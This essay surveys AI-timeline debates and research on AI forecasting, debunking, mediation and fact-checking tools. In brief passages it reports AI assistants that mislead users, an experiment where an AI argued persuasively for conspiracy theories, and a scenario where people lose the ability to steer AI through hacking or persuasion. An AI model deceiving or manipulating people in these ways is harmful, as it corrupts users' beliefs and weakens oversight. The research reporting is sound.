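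If better algorithms drive most of the growth, AI researchers working on algorithms could have a large effect even without new chips. But people found those algorithms while Anthropic's supply of computers was growing, and the training figure excludes the earlier experiments. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research. His article therefore makes a software-driven explosion more plausible, but it doesn't show that one could continue on a fixed number of chips.

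### The case for a slow transition

Even very fast AI research might not lead quickly to AI that is good at everything. In the AI Futures Model, though, the improvements that make AI a better researcher also lead to top-expert-dominating AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the modellers expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would exist by the end of that year. They evidently think the gap between these milestones could be months.

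Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think AI will then need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. An AI researcher can test a new algorithm overnight, but finding out whether a peace agreement holds may take years. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely, and nobody has measured how much data an AI adviser or mediator would need. Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, which leaves room for a transition of a decade or more.

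Others expect the delay to come after AI has become very capable. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI early but its effects on the world very late. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says their main argument is that electricity, radio and computers all arrived while the richest economies grew at about 2% a year, and none of them visibly raised growth. The opposing camp points out that growth was once perhaps 0.1% a year, and argues that it could rise again once AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots.

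Economic history is a poor guide to the length of the window, though, because the window closes when people can no longer steer AI. That could happen through hacking or persuasion before factories or growth rates change much. A slow economic transition would leave more time for decisions about jobs and taxes than for decisions about whether to build the next system.

### Would anyone notice, and who could take part?

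Anthropic's reports suggest that people could miss the start of the window. The company's warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when AI plausibly makes capabilities grow at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put the speedup just below a factor of two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

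METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. The delay did no obvious harm, because the threshold marks a speed-up well short of full automation. But four months would be a third of a 12-month window, and METR had far more access than outsiders normally get. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, and to say how much of their code AI both writes and reviews.

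Once the window opens, a charity or ministry that wants AI labour needs a company willing to sell it. Cotra expected this to be possible at first, because competition would keep the leading companies within about a month of one another. But if progress keeps accelerating, a one-month lead becomes a growing difference in ability. A company far ahead could keep its best system to itself and sell something only slightly better than its rivals' products.

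Some of that gap exists already. Kaplan's article included results for three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the public can't use. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That means people building a public forecasting tool in December had weaker AI than Anthropic's own researchers. This doesn't show that Anthropic is keeping its best models for itself, because companies often need time to test a model before release.

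Outsiders could also be priced out, because a company that can use its chips to train a better AI may charge a great deal to rent them out. Cotra suggests that funders hold shares in chip makers and other AI companies, whose value would probably rise with the price of computing. Funders could also buy chips and rent them out until the window opens, though they would still need an agreement to run the latest models on them. They would also have to decide faster than they do now. At Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra then worked, a grant sometimes went through four layers of staff, and she did not know what process would suit a billion-dollar decision.

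### Making the window longer

If there were a clear warning that superintelligence was 12 months away, Cotra would want to stretch the transition to ten years or more. She would rather AI improved slowly throughout than stopped for a decade and then jumped. Companies could put anywhere from none to all of their AI labour into making AI more capable, so moving some of it to defence would slow progress and use the extra time to prepare. The foreign ministry that needs two years before it can rely on an AI mediator would be too late in a one-year transition, but in a ten-year one it could use the mediator for most of that time.

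In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies slow down in stages. They would set common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its AI much better at research.

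Governments could limit computing power, but how well that would work depends on the same disputed questions about software and experiments. backslashN worries that if companies can train leading models with relatively little computing power, inspectors who watch only the largest clusters will miss dangerous projects. Tadepalli's analysis is more encouraging, since research that depends heavily on experiments would slow down if companies had less computing power. Inspectors would have to monitor everyday research as well as the biggest training runs to enforce such a limit.

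## Will AI learn to forecast and advise before it learns to do AI research?

A longer window is worth much less if AI is still a poor adviser when the window opens, as in Cotra's unlucky case. But AI might instead match the best human forecasters and analysts while people still run AI research, and governments could then have good advice from the start of the window.

### Why advice might come later

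Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought separated "understanding" from "building" and named four differences between them. First, builders usually get better feedback. A programmer learns within minutes whether new code runs, while an official who recommends sanctions may wait years for a result and never learn what would have happened without them. Second, builders can rely more on precise mathematical models. An engineer can simulate a bridge, but nobody has equations that predict how a cabinet will answer an ultimatum. Third, technology divides more easily into specialised parts, whereas a forecast about a war may draw on history, economics, logistics and the character of one general. Fourth, political bias distorts engineering less than it distorts policy.

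Finnveden saw exceptions to all four, and offered them as reasons why people might be able to speed up one kind of work without the other. The four still suggest that building will come first. Feedback probably matters most, because companies use it to train their models. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes part of coding agents' skill to ground truth, an independent check on whether an answer was right.

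Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. If AI learns fastest where people can measure success, it may help build such a technology before it can reliably warn people of the danger.

### Why it might keep up

Forecasting has improved along with many other skills as AI companies have built better general-purpose models. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the choice of model mattered most to how well bots did in the site's first four contests. Simple bots that gave a single prompt to one of the newest models finished in the top five.

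Forecasts, unlike most advice, can also be checked against what happens, so Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting tools without severe difficulty. A company whose AI could run its own experiments might have it write thousands of forecasting questions, test different methods on them and keep the methods that scored best.

Researchers are developing scalable oversight for work that is harder to check. It includes ways for people to spot-check parts of an argument that is too long or difficult to judge as a whole. Finnveden expects such methods to help most in fields with poor feedback, so they could help AI's ability to forecast and advise catch up with its ability to do AI research. It is much less clear how much they would help with an argument about foreign policy, where people also disagree about the individual steps.

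### Three possible orders

In December 2025, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* described three paths and what each would imply for preparing now.

On the first path, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence, and the institutions that have to deal with it are much like today's. People who expect this path should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow AI down by agreement. They have more reason to leave other problems until superintelligent AI can help, so the deferral argument fits this path best.

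On the second path, AI first speeds up the economy. Companies give it larger and larger tasks, some people become extremely rich and many lose their jobs. Research accelerates but still needs people, who learn by trial and error to manage AI about as capable as themselves. The intelligence explosion comes later. Knowing how to put vast amounts of AI labour to good use then matters more, as does having plans in case governments can't keep up with private companies. AI will also be a bigger public issue, so plans can more realistically depend on strong political will.

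On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background of services they already use. People with the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and could avoid serious mistakes. In that case, Forethought would prepare now for ambitious international coordination, and put less effort into plans that depend on today's ways of reaching collective decisions. It would also look for ways this path could go wrong, for example if AI assistants misled their users.

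Forethought thinks the silent explosion gets too much attention, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing AI already seems close to powering important changes. It leans towards thinking that AI could transform collective reasoning before anything like superintelligence exists, but it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described something closer to the second path. She thought AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s, and that weaker AI would have changed the world a good deal by then.

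AI can learn to forecast and advise while it is learning to do AI research, and people may be able to influence which comes first by investing more in some tools than in others. Anthropic's research sped up in 2026, which makes an early intelligence explosion more plausible than it seemed when Forethought wrote. But AI forecasters also improved quickly that year.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. Software generates and regularly updates its 1,000 questions. They are about future events, so the answers can't be in any system's training data. Half are dataset questions, about how a published series of figures, such as a share price or the number of deaths in a conflict, will change. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The two halves count equally towards the overall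 score.

The institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

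In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best AI on a sample of 200 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, equivalent to always missing by about 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively. AI's score was improving by 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that by the following spring the gap was 0.017 and the projected date was November 2026.

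AI reached this point a little sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched them in May on dataset questions, which suit language models because a forecaster can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, and Cassi's system was now the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

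AI systems that are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters may not be equally accurate. If they were, gaps as large as those for xAI and Google DeepMind would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the new questions. It admits that this estimate becomes less reliable every year, and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck.

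The market questions also have a weakness, because entrants can see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone had improved on that price. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that copied the price would have done about as well, so these scores are weak evidence of how AI would handle questions that have no market, as most of a foreign ministry's questions do not.

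Tests on past events can produce results sooner, but they are harder to trust. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025, eight months before the institute did. Its test used questions that had already resolved, and Metaculus was not convinced by the result. A system that searches the web may find pages written after the event, and the developers detected such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live trial, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

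### Bots against professionals

Metaculus compares bots with people answering the same questions in the same week. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the round from January to April 2026. The 173 bots forecast 297 questions, on everything from elections to petrol prices, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot picked through luck had no advantage in the final comparison.

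It then combined the forecasts within each team. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

*100 · ln(b/p)*

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The results for summer 2026 come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column below shows roughly what each average means: the probability the bots would have given to the true outcome if the professionals had given it 80%.

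| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals say 80% | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% | No |

The professionals' lead had almost disappeared by the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and 99 questions are too few to rule out a modest gap. In the spring, the bots' true score could have been as low as −4.9. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. But this contest avoids two of the main objections to ForecastBench, because the human forecasts are current and the bots have to qualify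 on separate questions. Together, the two tests are good evidence that AI has roughly matched top forecasters on events a few months away.

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals in the first four rounds, then nearly caught up between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Better models explain part of the change. Bot makers also got better at building software that searches for news, queries several models and combines their answers. In early 2025 a simple bot with one prompt won the contest, but a year later the best simple bot came 18th. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Seven of the ten best bot makers that spring were students or hobbyists. Forecasting may therefore have lagged partly because few people had worked on it.

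Forecasts for the models alone give later dates. In May 2026, Metaculus extended its trend in a straight line to project that simple bots would overtake professionals around June 2027. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were only six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match top forecasters by the end of 2026.

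Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the two were close. At the time, AI held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first.

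### Has forecasting kept pace with coding?

The two rates of progress are hard to compare. METR's longest time horizon for software tasks grew 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while Brier scores improved by small, fairly steady amounts. But a time horizon can keep growing, whereas some events are so unpredictable that no forecaster could get a Brier score near zero. Slow improvement in the score might therefore mean that AI is learning slowly, or that it is already close to the best possible score.

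It is better to compare when AI caught up with skilled people in each area. It roughly caught up on short-range forecasting questions in the first half of 2026. In November, METR found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. Models had probably passed people on shorter coding tasks well before then, so coding may have come first, but forecasting was not years behind.

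AI reached roughly the level of top human forecasters, at least on short-range questions, before it could do AI research without people. It still could not do so at the end of 2026.

AI forecasts are also far cheaper. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The most successful bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. For the price of one human forecast, an official could get hundreds from AI and ask about many more possibilities. Forethought's third path requires these abilities, but it also requires people to use them.

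### Forecasts that help someone choose

Contest questions are mostly about what will happen, but an official considering a treaty needs conditional forecasts of what would happen if it were signed or rejected. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting and would improve gradually. The institute expected to have better measurements within a few months.

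Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the treaty's effect. If countries tend to sign treaties when their relations are already improving, war will be rarer after a treaty even if the treaty has no effect. A forecaster can allow for this by adding the state of relations and other circumstances as conditions. Ten true-or-false conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

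Nobody can sign the treaty, see what happens, and then go back and not sign it, so the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. These comparisons can show whether AI confuses a cause with a coincidence, but real governments are much harder to predict than players in a game.

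### Can AI forecast AI?

Long-range forecasts can be checked against what happens, but too late to learn much from the results. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that practice on short-range questions can teach the wrong habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about the next ten years. Metaculus uses a similar rule in the prompt for its own bots, which tells them to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

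A rule like that could be especially harmful in forecasting AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some of the experts Alexander consulted also doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem. But if forecasters miss in the same direction every year, it is unlikely to be bad luck. An official who used their forecasts to decide when to prepare for automated AI research would tend to start too late.

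Finnveden suggests testing long-range forecasts on past events too. A developer could train a capable model only on text from before, say, 2016, ask it about 2026, and score the answers immediately. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models pretended not to know. Even with a properly trained model, the test would measure only how well AI could have forecast the past decade, and an intelligence explosion might be unlike anything in that decade.

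### Strategy, policy and philosophy

Much advice has no outcome that anyone can score. Strategy and policy have no widely used test comparable to ForecastBench, so nobody can project when AI will match the best human advisers.

In philosophy, it may be unclear what success would look like. Forethought gives the example of an AI that clarifies a concept. Readers are poor at telling whether the explanation has clarified anything or is only satisfying. If developers reward the answers people like, they may get a more persuasive model instead of a more accurate one. There is little direct evidence, but METR's test of grading philosophical arguments suggests that AI is behind in philosophy.

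Forethought thinks most of these tools can still become fairly good by relying on the underlying model's general judgment, and that several could already be very useful if someone built them. The shortage of ground truth becomes a problem when developers try to make a tool excellent, because they can't tell which changes improve it. An AI adviser might therefore improve quickly until it is about as good as a competent official, then much more slowly.

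Developers can ask human experts to judge an AI's advice, but AI research does not make those experts faster or cheaper. Suppose an AI policy adviser costs $1 million to engineer and $100,000 in experts' time. If AI cuts the engineering cost a hundredfold, to $10,000, the experts account for about 90% of the remaining cost. The time they need to assess each version would also limit how quickly developers could improve the adviser.

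## Do the existing tools improve people's judgement?

To find out whether a tool improves judgement, researchers have to compare the answers people give with it and without it. It is easier to measure how accurate the AI is on its own, but an official with an accurate AI adviser can still decide badly, by ignoring it when it is right or following it when it is wrong. It is also easier to measure how highly people rate the tool, but they might enjoy using it and judge no better than before.

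### Help with forecasting

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online participants to forecast six figures about five weeks ahead, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. A control group had a weaker model that would not make forecasts.

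The good GPT-4 Turbo assistant cut errors by 24% relative to the control group, and the bad one cut them by 28%. A question about the Bitcoin network's computing power seems to have confused many participants. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The bad assistant may have helped by at least getting people to think in numbers. The trial had no group working without AI and lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anyone became a better forecaster.

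The bad assistant may also have pushed people towards the same mistakes. Without the Bitcoin question, the assistant's users were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast had nearly twice the error of the control group's. This is weak evidence, because the result reverses when the question is included. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate and the crowd less accurate. A ministry that averages its analysts' forecasts might lose accuracy if they all consult the same flawed model.

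*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, they looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price, privately forecast the price a month later, and then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. But everyone forecast the same share, so if its price had jumped, the optimistic forecasts could have been more accurate.

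Newer models don't remove the problem. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with students and other adults in Berkeley, using questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. People worked in teams of three, with or without one of four AI models, and each entered a separate forecast. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better).

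| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI, using it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI, working through the question together | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of 0.136, barely better than the people without it. Most of them would have done better by copying the AI's forecast exactly. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that the AI strengthened their original opinion when it should have made them question it.

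The groups are tiny, and Ming sorted people into them after seeing how they worked, so the styles may not have caused the scores. The most successful group also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility. Polymarket's prices scored 0.035, so anyone who had looked them up would have matched that group. Ming plans a larger trial that assigns people to a style where possible.

In a side experiment, 30 people used a model that asked them questions instead of giving its answer. A slightly larger share worked in the most successful style (30%, compared with 21%), but those who would otherwise have copied the AI did no better than people without it. Users rated their satisfaction at one or two out of ten. A developer who relied on user ratings would drop such a tool before finding out whether it helped anyone learn to forecast.

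People may be able to improve AI forecasts only for a while. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where a human partner could change the result from about 1994 to 2004, before programs became much stronger than people. AI forecasters working alone have since roughly matched superforecasters on short-range questions. If they become more accurate than superforecasters, officials will mainly need to know when to accept a forecast they disagree with, and a tool could fail to teach them that even if its forecasts were excellent.

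### Correcting false beliefs

There is stronger evidence that conversations with AI can weaken false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their written answers and instructions to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20%.

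Later trials changed the subject or the circumstances. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a trial run in January 2025. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the original design and varied it to find out why it works. The table shows how much more belief fell than in a control group that talked to an AI about something unrelated.

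| Subject | Participants | Extra fall in belief (points out of 100) | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy theory, 2024 study | 2,190 in two experiments | 16.8 and 12.3 | No measurable fading after two months in the first experiment |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 | About half the effect left after a month |
| Trump and Kirk shootings | 472 and 1,042 | 7.0 and 7.5 | Mixed effects on beliefs about later events |
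| Any conspiracy theory, 2026 study | 903 in the experiment with a control group | 13.1 | Measured straight after the conversation |

The fading in the antisemitism trial is less serious than it looks, because a month later the treated group had kept 80% of its initial drop in belief. The measured effect halved largely because belief in the control group had also fallen.

Most of the persuasive effect comes from facts. In the 2026 repeat, the AI was about as effective when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its answers were half as long. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. A single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could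 be similarly persuasive if they had the same evidence to hand.

The effect was roughly half as large for the two shootings, about which little was known at the time. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution about what wasn't yet known. It still had a larger effect than a static list of the known facts, by 5.6 points for the Trump shooting and 6.5 for the Kirk shooting. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk conversations, Costello and colleagues found no significant effect on beliefs about a church attack that had happened since. Decisions about a newly trained AI model may resemble these cases more than they resemble the old conspiracy theories, because the relevant facts will often be missing.

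Chatbots don't always persuade people better than written material does. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes to different versions of a chatbot, one read government health material, and one did nothing. The written material raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children by 0.53 standard deviations, and the chatbots by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days the written material still had a modest effect and the chatbots had none. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who did nothing. The chatbots would have looked successful if the trial had compared them only with doing nothing and had ended on the first day.

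Fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the AI's arguments in the 2024 study to be true, according to the Science Media Centre. People who talked to it therefore ended up with more accurate beliefs, but they may not have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI arguing for the theory changed their beliefs about as much, on average, as one arguing against it. Participants also rated the arguments from the AI promoting the theory as stronger and more informative, and came to trust AI more.

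True arguments did have some advantage, since they produced more of the very large changes of mind, and later corrections undid the effect of the false ones. Instructing the misleading AI to use only accurate arguments also cut its effect by about two-thirds, but that protection depended on the developer giving the instruction. How much people gain from such a conversation depends heavily on whether the AI is honest, and their own ratings don't reliably show whether it is.

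### Finding common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator tested in a 2024 study, starts with short written opinions from a small group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

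According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the trial had 5,734 participants in Britain and compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the researchers got similar results in a demographically representative sample. The majority was modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

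The Habermas Machine chooses the statement it predicts people will endorse, so high endorsement shows that it works as intended. It doesn't show that the groups reached better conclusions, since a group can agree on a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe's related objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. This objection is weaker for a treaty, where agreement is much of what the parties want. But diplomats, unlike strangers discussing the voting age, have secrets and something to lose, so the results may not carry over to them.

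People who liked the AI's statements had already agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. In January 2026 Tessler and colleagues wrote that there had been relatively little testing of whether such tools work.

### Context notes on social media

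Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, adds short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write notes. Only people can rate the notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed.

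Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. Raters on the left and right also preferred the AI's notes on average, though by less towards the extremes. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Only 13% of its notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones, but the AI usually got to a post later and its notes received fewer ratings.

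Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for its owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their AI system wrote 52% of the notes shown to readers in June 2026. They also cite earlier research on Community Notes in general. In one study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and in another, 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

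The studies therefore provide evidence on accuracy, what raters like and what people share. But people might stop sharing a post because they no longer believe it or because they don't want to look foolish. A test of judgement would show some readers posts with AI-written notes and others the same posts without them, then ask both groups what they believed. It would then test both groups on new posts that had no notes.

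### Reviews of research evidence

An AI review of the research probably fits more easily into an official's existing work than the other tools do. Elicit describes an unfinished version of its software in which the user specifies which sources matter, and the software searches them and puts the possible outcomes in a table. Clicking on an entry shows the quotation it is based on. Most customers use the current product for more ordinary questions, such as how much disease antimicrobial resistance causes.

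This is a company's description of its product, and it doesn't compare users with non-users. The quotations help only those who check them, and a review can quote every source correctly while missing the study that matters most. To test such a tool, researchers could give policy analysts the same question and deadline, and let a randomly chosen half use the tool. Specialists who did not know which reports had AI help could count the false claims and missing studies, and judge whether each recommendation followed from the evidence.

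AI may also help where no research exists yet. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests AI predictions of study results on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt argues that when a decision-maker has no trial to consult, AI only needs to predict better than people do. That is a reasonable standard for accuracy, but someone would still have to test whether officials who see the predictions choose better policies.

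### A trial with officials

Of these trials, only the Nvidia experiment studied executives, and they forecast a share price rather than making a decision for their companies. The others studied members of the public. Officials might catch more of an AI's mistakes because they know their subject, or they might be more attached to their first opinion and use the AI to confirm it.

A trial could measure both possibilities. Suppose an official facing a yes-or-no decision would be right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The official switches to the AI's answer in a fraction *a* of the cases where only the AI is right, and in a fraction *b* of the cases where only the official is right. Advice then changes the official's chance of being right by

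*(1 − p)·q·a − p·(1 − q)·b.*

If the official is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, an official who switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements will be right 70% of the time. One who always switches will be right 80% of the time, and one who accepts all the correct advice and rejects three-quarters of the wrong advice will reach 89%. To measure *a* and *b*, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is very accurate, they might have to plant some mistakes and tell participants afterwards.

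By the standard formula, a trial needs about 350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. Fifty officials per group making seven decisions each would reach that number, but the trial should be larger because decisions by the same person or about the same event are not fully independent. For example, hundreds of people's forecasts of one share price provide much less evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

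The officials would need realistic cases whose outcomes the researchers could check. Some officials should work alone and others with colleagues, since many would talk to colleagues if they had no AI, and doing so helped the executives. The researchers should also score the AI by itself, to see whether people improve on its answers or make them worse.

Trials of these tools with officials should measure the quality of their decisions as well as their forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a business study in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered sales. Testing the officials again six months later, with and without the tool, would show whether the benefit lasted and whether they had learned anything themselves.

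### Is development effort the bottleneck?

Forethought argued in 2026 that many useful epistemic tools could probably work with existing models. It thought that model quality had been the main obstacle two years earlier, but that too little investment in building the tools had since become a bigger one. Stuhlmüller had also said in October 2025 that many such tools were possible with the AI available then.

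The debunking trials support the point about models. GPT-4 Turbo was already good enough in 2024, and an experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2 found an effect of about the same size. Community Notes supports the point about investment. After X opened the feature to AI writers and developers built them, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86%. But X already had readers, raters and a way to select notes. The antisemitism researchers have put a public debunking chatbot online, and they say a central difficulty is getting people to talk to it.

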